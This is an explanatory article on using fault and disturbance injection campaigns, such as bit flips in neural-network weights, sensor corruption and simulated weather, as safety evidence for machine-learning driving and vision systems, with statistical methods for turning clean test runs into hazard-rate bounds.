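# Fault and disturbance injection campaigns as evidence of robustness in machine-learning perception and control systems

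## What an injection campaign is and which claims it can support

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a system to see how it behaves. Engineers have done this to computers since the 1970s, and they now do it to the machine-learning components that steer cars and fly drones. A fault or disturbance injection campaign is a planned series of runs in which testers introduce chosen faults (a flipped bit, a cracked lens) or disturbances (wind, glare, rain) and record each outcome. This saves time, because a car may drive for years before radiation flips an important bit in its memory, while a tester can flip that bit in every run. But the campaign doesn't measure how often the bit would flip by itself, and testers need that rate from another source before they can use the results to make a claim about safety on the road.

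### From a flipped bit to a collision

Openpilot is driver-assistance software from Comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while a human driver supervises. Its central neural network, Supercombo, takes in camera, radar and GPS data and predicts, among other things, the path the car should follow. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted this network while it drove a car in the CARLA driving simulator.

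In one of the acceleration runs, the car cruises at 35 mph, 50 m behind another. At a chosen moment, two bits flip in the network's weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and sit in memory while the network runs. The flipped bits are the fault. When the next camera image arrives, the network computes with wrong weights and predicts a path that stretches too far forward. This wrong internal state is the error, and it recurs with every new image because the weights stay wrong. The planning software accepts the path, the car speeds up, and the gap to the car ahead shrinks below a safe following distance. This is a failure because the car's outward behavior is now wrong. The short gap is also a hazard, a state that can lead to harm. The gap became unsafe in 60% of the acceleration runs, and the car hit the one ahead in 43.75%, typically about five seconds after the flip.

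*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Identifying the fault is partly a choice, since one can trace a collision to flipped bits, to the radiation that flipped them, or to a memory chip with too little protection. A failure of one component can also be a fault for the next. When Supercombo outputs a wrong path, the network has failed, and for the planning software that path is an external fault. Campaigns therefore differ in whose failures they count. Testing an image classifier alone can show that it produces wrong labels, but not whether a car that uses those labels would do anything dangerous.

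Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, either redundancy in the system, intended or not, compensates for the error, or the system never uses the wrong value or overwrites it first. A fault is masked when its effect disappears before reaching the output. How much masking occurs in a network depends on the kind of output it produces. A classifier reports the class with the highest score, so a small shift in the scores leaves the label unchanged. Supercombo's last layers output distances and speeds as plain numbers, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such layers cannot mask a distortion from earlier layers. The position of the flipped bit also matters. The damaging flips Zhao and colleagues found were mostly in a weight's sign or exponent, which set its direction and order of magnitude, and rarely in its trailing digits. A wrong output that arrives without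 a crash, a hang or a warning is called silent data corruption. It is difficult for a supervising driver to handle because there is no signal to take over.

A disturbance, such as a low sun or a gust of wind, is an outside influence on a system that works as its makers built it. If the network then overlooks a pedestrian because its training images included few with a low sun, the cause is a functional insufficiency, a limit of design or training that leads to wrong behaviour without any defect. Disturbances are not always easy to separate from faults. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) shows the all-round view from a car with an insect on its rear camera lens. The software had stitched the view together as usual, and a giant fly appeared to block the way. In the older taxonomy, noisy inputs are external faults, which do harm only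 where the system already has an internal vulnerability. The distinction between faults and disturbances is still worth keeping because an engineer can't use records of memory failures to estimate how often it rains.

### Fault injection before machine learning

The first experimenters shorted connections on circuit boards and observed how the machine responded. By 1990, researchers had purpose-built tools. *Fault injection for dependability validation*, published that year, described one called MESSALINE, which injected faults at the pins of chips in a working prototype. Physical injection of this kind is realistic but hard to control and repeat, and during the following decade many groups moved to software that imitates the effects of hardware faults by writing wrong values into memory or program code.

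Researchers have also studied fault representativeness, meaning how plausible injected faults are as stand-ins for real ones. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) compares four ways of injecting faults into one fault-tolerant computer, the MARS system from Vienna. The faults were injected with heavy-ion radiation, at the pins, with electromagnetic interference and through software. The computer ran a control program for keeping a ball rolling on a tilting plate. One processing node received the faults, a second "golden" node did the same work undisturbed, and a third compared their messages. Records of real faults would have been a better basis for comparison, but they are scarce, so the group compared the techniques with each other and conceded that this is only indirect evidence. If the techniques produce similar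 errors, a campaign can use the most convenient one, but if the errors differ, it needs more than one technique.

The same worry has arisen again with neural-network hardware. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) sorts earlier work into simulation, experiments on FPGAs (chips with reprogrammable circuits) and experiments on finished commercial chips. Fault rates from FPGAs do not carry over directly to finished chips because the methods of disturbing them differ.

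Older injection campaigns mostly tested fault-tolerance mechanisms, which were specified to catch errors. A learned driving system may have few or no such mechanisms, in which case the campaign tests the driving itself, which seldom has a complete specification.

### The parts of a campaign

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, described a campaign by four sets: the faults, the activations (input data that exercise the system and the fault), the readouts and the measures computed from them. Each experiment picks one fault and one activation and collects the readouts. For a car or an aircraft, the activations are driving or flight scenarios, and the fault-free run and the pass/fail rule also deserve separate mention.

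The fault model specifies what the testers inject, where, when, for how long and how strongly. In the openpilot campaign, they inject a pair of bit flips. Zhao and colleagues chose pairs because the usual error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a word but not two. Such memory does normally detect the double flip, however, so the fault model implicitly assumes that the computer keeps using the damaged weights after detection. If the computer instead stopped and reloaded the network, the collision would not occur. Nascimento and colleagues classify faults by duration as permanent, transient or intermittent. An intermittent fault comes and goes, like a loose connection in a LiDAR (a laser distance sensor) that fails only at certain temperatures. A bit flip in a stored weight falls between these classes because its cause lasts an instant but its effect remains until something rewrites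 the memory.

The scenarios in a campaign determine which faults can affect the system's behaviour. The openpilot campaign had four, all starting at 35 mph with a 50 m gap: a curve, a slowdown to 20 mph at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. With five kinds of injected misbehaviour and 20 repetitions of each, this made 400 runs of up to 60 simulated seconds, none of which provide evidence about motorway speeds. Scenarios also affect how many results the testers can count. Arlat and colleagues noted in 1993 that an injected fault may never become active during the run, in which case the experiment doesn't show how well the system handles errors. Suppose that only 100 of 300 injected flips affect any computation, and none does harm. The testers then have 300 clean results if they count flips and 100 if they count active faults. Either count is legitimate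 as long as everyone uses it consistently afterwards.

The fault-free run repeats the test without the injection. In the openpilot campaign, the car left its lane in 1% of the fault-free runs and in 1% of the runs with randomly chosen bit flips. Without the first figure, a reader would blame the flips for a weakness of the healthy system or the simulator. One fault-free run is rarely enough because simulated traffic varies from run to run. Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 of their 18,356 simulations without an injection.

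*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), which presents an injection tool of the same name, uses a typical set of measurements: how often a simulated car completed its trip, how many traffic violations and accidents it had per kilometre, and how much time passed between the injection and the first violation. The time matters because a driver or a monitoring program might step in. In the openpilot campaign, a forced steer to the right led to a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average, which leaves a human very little time to react. The choice of when to stop observing also matters. As Arlat and colleagues observed, if a run ends before the event occurs, the readouts cannot show whether it was about to happen or would never have happened.

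The last part of a campaign is the pass/fail rule, which determines whether a run counts as a violation. One rule that Zhao and colleagues used to mark dangerous moments depends on headway time, the gap divided by the car's speed. Their example limit of 2.5 seconds is a gap of about 39 m at 35 mph. Counting unsafe gaps instead of collisions changes the result of the acceleration runs from 43.75% to 60%, even though the car drove the same way. A rule can also be wrong without the testers noticing. For example, a car that stops dead in a live lane passes a rule about collisions if the simulator puts no one behind it. Avižienis and colleagues say that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since a service may meet its specification and still be unacceptable to its users.

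### Where faults enter a learned system

Hardware fault injection is the closest to the physics. Testers can aim lasers or electromagnetic pulses at a chip, or flip bits in a simulation of it. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, explain that the interest is commercial. The traditional protection, duplicating the computation, costs too much for neural networks, so designers want to know which errors they can safely ignore.

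One level up, testers can corrupt the network's weights or its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input (a different sense of the word from the activation of a fault). A corrupted weight affects every input until it is repaired, while a corrupted activation normally affects only one. Testers can also corrupt the sensor data. Jha and colleagues added simulated water drops, noise and occlusions to the camera image before the network received it. Testers can alter the perception output, the list of objects and positions that goes to the planner, without changing the sensors or network, for instance by deleting a car from the list. They can also target the commands and the actuators that carry them out, such as motors and brakes, or delay the commands. In AVFI's simulator, which ran at 15 frames a second, a delay of 30 frames put two seconds between a decision and its execution,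 and traffic violations per kilometre rose markedly. Finally, testers can change the surroundings without altering the machine.

An injection near the hardware resembles a physical fault, and its frequency is at least in principle measurable, but masking removes the effect of most injections, so a campaign needs a great many of them. An injection at the perception output directly tests whether the planner can handle perception errors. Nascimento and colleagues inject there on purpose, so that their test does not depend on any particular sensor or network. However, a car missing from the object list could result from a bit flip, fog or poor training, and component failure data do not include a rate for such an error.

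### Three claims that need different support

Results of this kind usually become part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances it was designed for. The argument starts from a broad claim, such as that a car keeps a safe distance on dry motorways by day, divides it into narrower claims, and supports the narrowest with test results, calculations or inspections. Each step has to hold, so a reviewer has to ask whether the claim that rests directly on the campaign follows from its runs.

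The claim that a fault can cause a hazard requires the least evidence. One run is enough, provided that the fault could occur in practice, that the same run without the injection stays clean, and that the crash is not an artefact of the simulator. Guided search suits this claim because it picks injections by how likely they are to cause a violation. Zhao and colleagues searched the 100 most influential weights for the worst bits and flipped them at the worst moments, and 85.5% of their 400 runs ended in a collision. A developer can use the results as a list of weights to protect. A clean run is much weaker evidence for the opposite claim, that a fault is harmless, because the same flip a few seconds later might have happened as another car braked.

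The claim that a given share of faults causes a hazard needs a random sample from a stated population. The 85.5% comes from a search for the worst cases, so it cannot support such a claim. In the same study, flipping two randomly chosen bits caused no accidents, but this result covers only sign bits, because the random flips were limited to them. Even a small share of dangerous faults can be a large number. According to the study, a production system of this kind has more than 53 billion possible double flips. If 1% of them were dangerous, a random sample would look reassuring, but there would still be 530 million dangerous pairs for a search or an attacker to find. The sample size needed for a given precision can be found with a standard calculation, which is already used in work on image classifiers.

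"The hazard rate is below a limit" is what a safety case for a product normally needs, and for this the campaign alone can never be enough. Injection results are conditional probabilities: they describe what happens given that the fault is there. Arlat and colleagues insisted in 1993 that one has to combine them with the rates at which faults occur and become active, and remarked that few studies of real systems did so. In its simplest form the combination is

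**hazard rate = Σ (occurrence rate of fault *i*) × (probability of a hazard, given fault *i*)**

where the sum runs over all the faults under consideration. The formula treats faults as arriving one at a time, so it leaves out two faults that are harmless singly and dangerous together. It also leaves out the hazards that the healthy system produces, like the 1% of lane departures above, and those go on top.

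### A worked example

Imagine a team that draws 300 memory faults at random, injects each into a randomly drawn scenario and sees no hazard. (The numbers are invented.) The best estimate of the hazard probability is zero, which nobody should believe. A better question is how large the probability could be without making such a clean record surprising. If each run has probability *p* of a hazard, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, and any larger *p* would make the clean record less likely than that. For *n* clean runs the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. Here it gives 3/300,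 or 1%. (This is a one-sided bound. Someone who insists on the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval gets about 1.2%.)

Suppose that memory faults of this kind occur 10^-6 times an hour. They then cause hazards at a rate below about 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8 an hour. The lecture notes *Dependability foundations* cite 10^-9 as a design target for avionics failure rates. To lower the bound to 10^-9, the team would need 3,000 clean runs instead of 300, and a single hazard among the 3,000 would raise the bound by more than 50%.

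The small number comes mostly from the occurrence rate, which the team did not test. The rate contributed a factor of a million, and testing contributed a factor of a hundred. If the rate is an old estimate for another memory chip and is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer is wrong by the same factor. The 95% figure does not account for this error because it covers only the 300 runs.

Those runs have to be independent. Fifteen bit pairs repeated 20 times each do not make 300 independent draws, because repeating one pair in one scenario provides a good deal of information about that pair and almost none about the rest. The faults also have to be representative, which means that the team draws them with the frequencies at which they occur in service. A uniform draw over all bits is wrong if real flips cluster in one hot corner of a chip. Scenarios have to be representative too, so Arlat and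 colleagues recommended sampling both faults and scenarios from what the system can expect in operation. Injection timing can also change the results substantially. When Zhao and colleagues injected their selected bits at random times between the 20th and 40th second, unsafe following distances appeared in 31% of runs, compared with 42.25% when they waited for a dangerous moment.

The pass/fail rule must also be correct. If it misses half of the hazards, the true bound is 2%. Each run must last as long as the fault would. This is easy to overlook with corrupted weights, which could persist for hours until the next restart, far longer than a 60-second run. The simulator must respond as the real driving environment would. The occurrence rate must refer to the same faults as the sample, whether those are all bit flips or only active ones. The tested network must also be the one in the car, because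 retraining replaces the weights and the old bound then no longer applies.

When a campaign covers several kinds of fault, the team has to add up the terms, and the 3/*n* rule handles this poorly because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. If ten equally frequent classes of fault each have 300 clean runs, the rule gives a bound of 1% for each class. Combining those bounds still gives 1% for a fault from any class, whereas pooling all 3,000 runs gives 0.1%. Pooling is justified here because the team sampled each class in proportion to its frequency, which again requires knowing the frequencies.

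### Why rain needs a measure of exposure

The formula works with faults because a fault is an event, and a manufacturer can estimate, for example, how many times a memory cell will fail in a million hours. Rain doesn't come from a component, so it has no failure rate. It lasts for a time and varies in intensity, and a car's exposure to it depends on where and when people drive, so the same car would meet more rain in Bergen than in Phoenix.

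For disturbances, the first factor becomes the share of operating time that the system spends in each condition, and the second becomes the hazard rate per hour in that condition. Weather records and driving logs can supply the first factor if they distinguish drizzle from heavy rain and show which conditions occur together, since rain at night tests the system differently from rain at noon.

After the switch, a clean test record supports a much weaker bound. Suppose the imaginary team drives 300 hours in rain without a hazard. By the same reasoning as before, the hazard rate in rain is below about 3/300, or one per hundred hours. If it rains during a tenth of all driving, rain contributes at most about 10^-3 hazards per hour of driving. An equally clean record for memory faults gave a bound of 10^-8. The gap of five orders of magnitude arises because rain is common and memory faults are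 rare, not because of how the car handles rain. A low bound for rain therefore has to come almost entirely from the tests. A manufacturer can reduce the exposure by excluding heavy rain from the operating conditions, but the car must then detect heavy rain reliably, and that detector needs its own campaign.

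## Bit flips in image classifiers: estimating a failure rate from a sample

An image classifier is a convenient place to measure how often a memory fault does harm, because testers only need to check whether the label changes. But the number of possible faults is large. ResNet8, a small network that sorts thumbnail pictures into ten classes, needs 9,437,184 injections to cover its activations alone, and larger networks need hundreds of millions. Testers therefore flip a random sample of bits and estimate the overall failure rate from it, which they call statistical fault injection. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the sample much smaller and checks it on ResNet8 against a campaign that injected every fault. That check shows whether a sample can stand in for the full set of simulated faults. It doesn't show whether the simulated faults resemble what goes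 wrong in a real chip, and the evidence on that question is less reassuring.

### One bit, very different damage

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its power of two, and 23 fraction bits that set its remaining digits. The exponent is stored with 127 added, so 0.5, or 2^-1, has 126 in its exponent field, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 254 and the number to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by only about 6 × 10^-8, which almost never changes the label.

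The stored value matters as much as the position. The top exponent bit of 3.0 is already 1, so flipping it leaves about 6 × 10^-39, effectively zero. The same flip turns a stored zero into 2. Three places further down, at bit 27, a flip multiplies or divides by 65,536, and the pattern reverses, with 0.5 shrinking to almost nothing and 3.0 growing to 196,608. Bires and colleagues made 65,536 injections at each of these two positions in one layer of ResNet8 and plotted accuracy against the original value. Accuracy hardly moved in some ranges of values and dropped sharply in others. A campaign that treats all the numbers in a layer alike will spend most of its time on flips whose outcome is nearly certain.

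Testers usually flip bits in software, with tools such as Ares, TensorFI (for networks written in TensorFlow) and PyTorchFI (for PyTorch). Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) adapted PyTorchFI for their experiments in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*. PyTorchFI can overwrite weights before the network runs or intercept a layer's output while it is running. Neither operation requires any knowledge of the chip, which makes the tools popular but also leads people to doubt their results.

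### How large a sample

The sample size comes from survey statistics, and Leveugle and colleagues brought the formula into fault injection in 2009:

**n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))**

Here *N* is the number of possible faults, *e* the margin of error, *t* a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%) and *p* the failure rate. Testers don't know *p* in advance, so they use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of 1% and a very large *N*, the result is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 injections. For the 9.4 million faults of ResNet8 it is 9,594, so the size of the network barely affects the sample size. At 99% confidence, which Bires and colleagues chose, the number rises to about 16,600. These figures are for one estimate, and testers normally need more injections in total because they want a separate estimate for every layer and bit position.

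The margin of 1% is absolute, meaning one percentage point. If the failure rate is 30%, this is precise enough for most purposes. If it is 0.1%, the margin allows an estimate anywhere from zero to 1.1%, which is up to eleven times the true rate. A sample of 9,604 injections would be somewhat more precise than this, because rare events vary less than the worst case used in the formula. It would contain about ten failures and put the rate between roughly 0.04% and 0.16%. To find the rate to within a tenth of its value, the testers would need about 384,000 injections.

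Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found rates this low in *ENFOR-SA* when they flipped bits in the registers of a simulated accelerator chip running ten image classifiers. The share of flips that changed the label ranged from 0.11% to 1.00% across the classifiers. A margin of error of one percentage point is at least as large as each of these rates and too wide to distinguish the best network from the worst.

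### How TreeFI spends its injections

TreeFI first records which values occur as activations and weights. For activations, it runs the fault-free network on validation images and counts each layer's output values, grouping those that differ by less than 10^-4. Sorting the raw values could take more than a day, while the grouped counts take seconds. For weights, it reads the stored parameters.

Next it divides the range of values into intervals, separately for each layer and bit position. It does this with a regression tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a range where the quantity of interest changes most. Here that quantity is how much the flip changes the value, which can be calculated without running the network again. About 15 intervals were enough in every case.

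Each interval then gets a risk score *r* between 0 and 1:

**r = σ(s · (d − log₁₀(γ · a_max)))**

In this formula, *d* is the average size of the change on a logarithmic scale, *a_max* is the largest value that the layer produces without faults, and σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A flip that changes a number by far less than the layer's normal range scores near 0, and one that pushes it far outside that range scores near 1. γ shifts the curve's midpoint, and *s* sets its steepness.

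The number of injections in an interval is proportional to *W*√(*r*(1 − *r*)), where *W* is the share of the layer's values in that interval. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *r*. It is largest when *r* is 0.5 and zero when *r* is 0 or 1, so the method makes few injections where flips almost never or almost always change the label. After the injections, TreeFI multiplies the failure rate measured in each interval by *W* and adds up the results.

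In an invented example, 90% of a layer's values fall into an interval with a score of 0.01 and 10% into one with a score of 0.5. Of 1,000 injections, the first interval gets 642 and the second 358. If no injection in the first interval changes the label and 40% of those in the second do, the estimated failure rate is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. Dividing the number of failures by 1,000 without weighting the intervals would give about 14%.

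The score is a guess, since it depends on the size of the change in one number and not on how that change affects the network's output. A bad guess doesn't bias the estimate, because the failure rates come from real injections. But the guess also determines the sample size, so a score wrongly close to 0 or 1 can leave an interval with too few injections to stay within the intended margin of error. When Bires and colleagues varied the settings, this happened in 28 of 88 combinations, while the other 60 stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive result for every layer and bit. The 28 that missed the margin had steep curves. Every combination with *s* at 3 or below passed, and the main experiments used 2.

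### How well the sample matched

The exhaustive ResNet8 campaign used 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. TreeFI identified the same vulnerable layers and bits, and its average errors stayed within the one-point margin. For the layers and bits that failed most often, its estimates were also closer to the true values than those of two earlier sampling methods. Changing γ from 1 to 10 moved the average error by less than 0.05 points. With γ at 10, TreeFI took 28 minutes, compared with 7 hours and 13 minutes for the older one-shot method, in which the whole sample is chosen in advance without considering ranges of values.

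Bires and colleagues give these numbers of injections for faults in activations:

| Network | Images | Every fault | Older one-shot method | TreeFI, γ = 10 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | CIFAR-10 | 9,437,184 | 740,354 | 34,934 | 21.2× |
| RepVGG-A0 | CIFAR-10 | 14,024,704 | 1,812,919 | 103,552 | 17.5× |
| DeiT-Tiny | ImageNet | 58,097,664 | 1,664,695 | 34,816 | 47.8× |
| DeiT-Small | ImageNet | 116,195,328 | 1,749,489 | 24,254 | 72.1× |
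| DeiT-Base | ImageNet | 232,390,656 | 1,781,928 | 26,970 | 66.1× |

The average saving is 44.9-fold, but it depends on γ, and the most cautious setting saves only 5.9-fold on RepVGG-A0. For weights, where the team set γ to 20, the savings ranged from 6.4-fold to 17.9-fold and averaged 11.2-fold. Weights vary less than activations, so sorting them by value helps less. The weight campaigns covered all of ResNet8 but only ten layers of RepVGG-A0 and six of DeiT-Tiny.

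The largest reductions in injections are on the DeiT networks, which are transformers and which nobody could check exhaustively. On the first layer of DeiT-Tiny, TreeFI made 1,042 injections where the older method made 139,778. The worst-case formula would require about 16,600 for a single bit position, so nearly all of the reduction depends on the risk scores being roughly right for a kind of network on which no complete campaign exists. The older method finished three layers of DeiT-Tiny in 111 hours, and its results matched TreeFI's after the team reweighted them by interval. This offers some reassurance, but both sets of results are estimates from samples.

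The pass/fail rule is also crude. A run fails if its label differs from the fault-free label, even if the fault-free label was wrong. A flip that corrects a mistake therefore counts as a failure, and a change from one breed of dog to another counts as much as a change from a dog to a lorry.

### Single flips and real chips

Bires and colleagues assume one independent bit flip per run and say they did not set out to test whether this is realistic. Others have tested this assumption, starting with particle-beam experiments.

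Neutrons from cosmic rays strike chips on the ground so rarely that waiting for an error is impractical. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) put graphics processors (GPUs) into neutron beams about eight orders of magnitude stronger than the natural flux. Their runs correspond to more than 380,000 years of ordinary operation. They kept the error rate below one per 1,000 executions so that two hits would hardly ever fall in the same run. One network they tested, YOLOv3, finds objects in street scenes. When the beam silently corrupted its output, the detected objects changed in 21% of cases at 16-bit precision and 27% at 32-bit.

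The group then tried to reproduce those shares by corrupting the results of individual GPU instructions. Single bit flips matched the beam results poorly, but a mix of four kinds of fault came very close. The mix included writing random numbers or zeros into all 32 threads of a warp, the group of threads that a GPU runs in step. It produced 3.53 times as many serious errors as single flips at 16 bits and 8.66 times as many at 32 bits. The agreement with the beam calls for some caution, because the testers injected faults only into video frames on which the beam had already caused serious errors, and they made 2,000 injections of each kind without knowing how often each kind occurs in the beam.

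Comparison with a circuit simulation shows an error in the opposite direction. Tonetto and colleagues ran their ten classifiers on a simulated systolic array, a grid of small units that multiply numbers and pass them to their neighbours. They made nearly 42 million injections, some into the array's registers and some directly into the software's variables. On average, 2.98% of the software flips changed the label but only 0.55% of the register flips did, so software injection overestimated the hardware rate by a factor of 5.3. The factor was 1.6 for GoogLeNet and almost 11 for DeiT-Tiny. The ranking of the networks also changed. DeiT-Tiny appeared the most fragile under software injection, at 9.95%, but MobileNetV2 was slightly worse in the simulated circuit.

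The two findings are compatible. A flip in a register causes a failure only if it corrupts a number visible to software and that wrong number changes the label. Many flips never get that far, for example because the chip multiplies the corrupted weight by zero. Software injection skips the first step, so it overestimates the failure rate. It also assumes that only one bit of the number is wrong, which makes it underestimate the rate on a GPU. Which error is larger depends on the chip and the number format. An engineer therefore can't simply multiply the flip rate of a chip's registers by a failure rate for software variables.

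Some hardware faults have no software counterpart. In the systolic array, a control bit determines when each unit takes over the running total from the unit above it. If that bit flips during a calculation, the error passes down the whole column, so the top rows are the most critical. A designer could use this to decide which units to protect, but could not learn it from a list of sensitive weights.

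In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the values that reach memory when a gate inside a data-centre GPU is stuck at 0 or 1. They used more than three million hours of computing time to simulate the chip gate by gate as it ran 63 small test programs. Of some 600 million corrupted values, about half were zero. Another 1% were infinities or "not a number" codes, which software can easily spot, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Fewer than 40% of these had a single flipped bit. The exponent bits, which do the most damage in the example of 0.5, flipped least often. The wrong values also appeared at regular intervals in memory, whereas statistical injection assumes that they are independent. These are permanent defects in simple programs, so the percentages don't transfer directly to temporary radiation faults in a full network, but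 it would be surprising if single flips were the rule there.

On a chip with memory protection, a campaign of single flips in stored weights is even less representative of real faults, because it largely simulates those that the hardware already repairs. Error-correcting codes repair single flips in the memories but don't cover the arithmetic and control circuits. In the neutron experiments, switching the codes on reduced silent errors in three networks by between 14% and 22%, but the serious ones hardly became rarer. With YOLOv1, an older detector, the share of silent errors that changed the detections rose from 8% to 61%. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports similar evidence from a proton-beam test of a Google TPU, a chip built for neural networks. Wrong results appeared without any memory alarm, and errors came mainly from the logic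 and the small on-chip memories.

Beam tests can also reveal events that nobody thought to simulate. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports tests of a network that classified handwritten digits on a reprogrammable chip in a neutron beam. Its accuracy stayed at around 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but fell abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours. Faults outside the stored connection weights, the only part targeted in the simulations, may have caused these drops. The drawback of a beam, as *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) points out, is that testers can observe few signals inside the chip and so learn little about how an error spread.

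The choice of fault injection method can also change a design decision. Esposito and colleagues compared three ways of protecting a network in software, once with flips in the weights and once with permanent faults in a GPU's registers and arithmetic units. The share of faults that changed the label differed by a factor of up to three for unprotected MobileNetV2, and the ranking of the protections changed completely. On ResNet18, protection appeared to make little difference under weight flips, but two of the three methods made things worse under the GPU faults. Up to 47.5% of the register faults caused a crash, while none of the weight flips did. Some of the difference comes from comparing temporary flips with permanent faults, although the team tried to match the number of wrong bits in a second round.

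### What fails in data centres

The best field data come from companies that train large language models, because they run enough chips to see rare faults. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, checked running training jobs at ByteDance by repeating suspicious calculations and comparing the results bit by bit. In 35 million GPU-hours they confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about one incident per two million GPU-hours. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while training on 16,000 GPUs. If all the GPUs were in use throughout, that is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Both rates are probably underestimates, because the ByteDance team checked only a sample of some operations and Meta's count leaves out corruption that didn't stop the job.

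These occurrence rates are for a different kind of fault from the one TreeFI samples. Every incident in the ByteDance study came from a lasting defect and recurred on the same device. On one GPU, a multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10^20 occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity, but only for certain ranges of input. On another GPU, the errors appeared in groups of four at regular intervals across the result, and the team traced them to one matrix unit.

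Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year. Some devices gave a wrong answer every time they repeated the triggering calculation, others once in a hundred million attempts. The usual diagnostic tests missed more than 60% of them. The group found no link with memory alarms and ruled out memory as a source. Lei and colleagues, however, found one case, among many other faults, of the textbook fault: a single-bit flip in GPU memory that got past the error-correcting code.

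Tung and colleagues cite reports on CPUs in Alibaba's data centres in which 72% to 98% of corrupted values had exactly one flipped bit. The single-flip model may therefore suit a network running on a CPU better than the same network on a GPU.

Lasting defects also change what an average rate means. If bit flips occur independently across a fleet of cars, every car has about the same small risk. If a few chips are defective instead, the fleet average can be the same, but most cars never have the fault and a few have it repeatedly, perhaps whenever the camera image produces numbers in the range that triggers it. Chips in cars differ from chips in a data centre, and none of these studies shows how often such defects cause faults on the road.

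### The case for injecting in software

Bires and colleagues answer the realism objection by limiting their claim. They wanted a set of faults they could count completely, so that they could compare the sample's estimate with the true failure rate. They expect the method to work for other fault models that specify how the fault changes a value, but they have tested it only on 32-bit numbers.

Others defend the practice because it is faster and more convenient. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) concedes that software injection is less accurate, but it is quick, needs no access to the hardware and works whatever chip the network ends up on. A developer can use it before the chip exists. By comparison, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that a circuit-level injection campaign on GPU matrix multiplication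 would take 480,000 hours for just one configuration. The argument from speed has weakened for some chips, though. Tonetto and colleagues simulate only the part of the array that receives the fault and leave the rest to ordinary software, which made their campaigns just 6% slower on average than pure software injection. They could do this because the design of their array is open.

A third reply is that software results can be corrected. *Thales* (2022) weighted software faults by how likely the hardware is to produce them and compared the results with circuit simulation. For one small layer, it simulated all 2.629 billion possible flips, covering every register at every clock cycle, and the weighted estimates matched well. Tung and colleagues likewise offer their statistics as a template for software tools, which would inject zeros, multi-bit errors and regular patterns in the proportions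 found at gate level. TreeFI's results could be partly corrected this way, because they are reported separately for each layer and bit position and an engineer could give the exponent bits less weight. But reweighting single flips cannot show what happens when 32 neighbouring values go wrong together.

All such corrections need data about a particular chip, and manufacturers keep that data confidential. Tung and colleagues don't name the GPU they simulated, and the neutron study gives its error rates only relative to one another, to avoid revealing commercially sensitive figures. A team that wants to put errors per hour into a safety case has to get the rate from the manufacturer or measure it at a beam facility.

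## DriveFI: searching two driving systems for the faults that cause hazards

A changed label counts as a failure in a classifier test, but a car that receives one wrong label usually drives on safely because a new camera image arrives a fraction of a second later. Testers who inject faults into a whole driving system therefore see few failures. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) reported an extreme case in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used their tool, DriveFI, to make 5,000 random injections into two industrial driving systems, and none caused a hazard. A search program then selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them caused hazards. Later researchers cite this contrast as a reason to search for dangerous faults instead of sampling at random. The search clearly worked, but the contrast is weaker evidence against random testing than it looks, because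 most of the random injections were of a different kind from the selected faults.

### The forerunners

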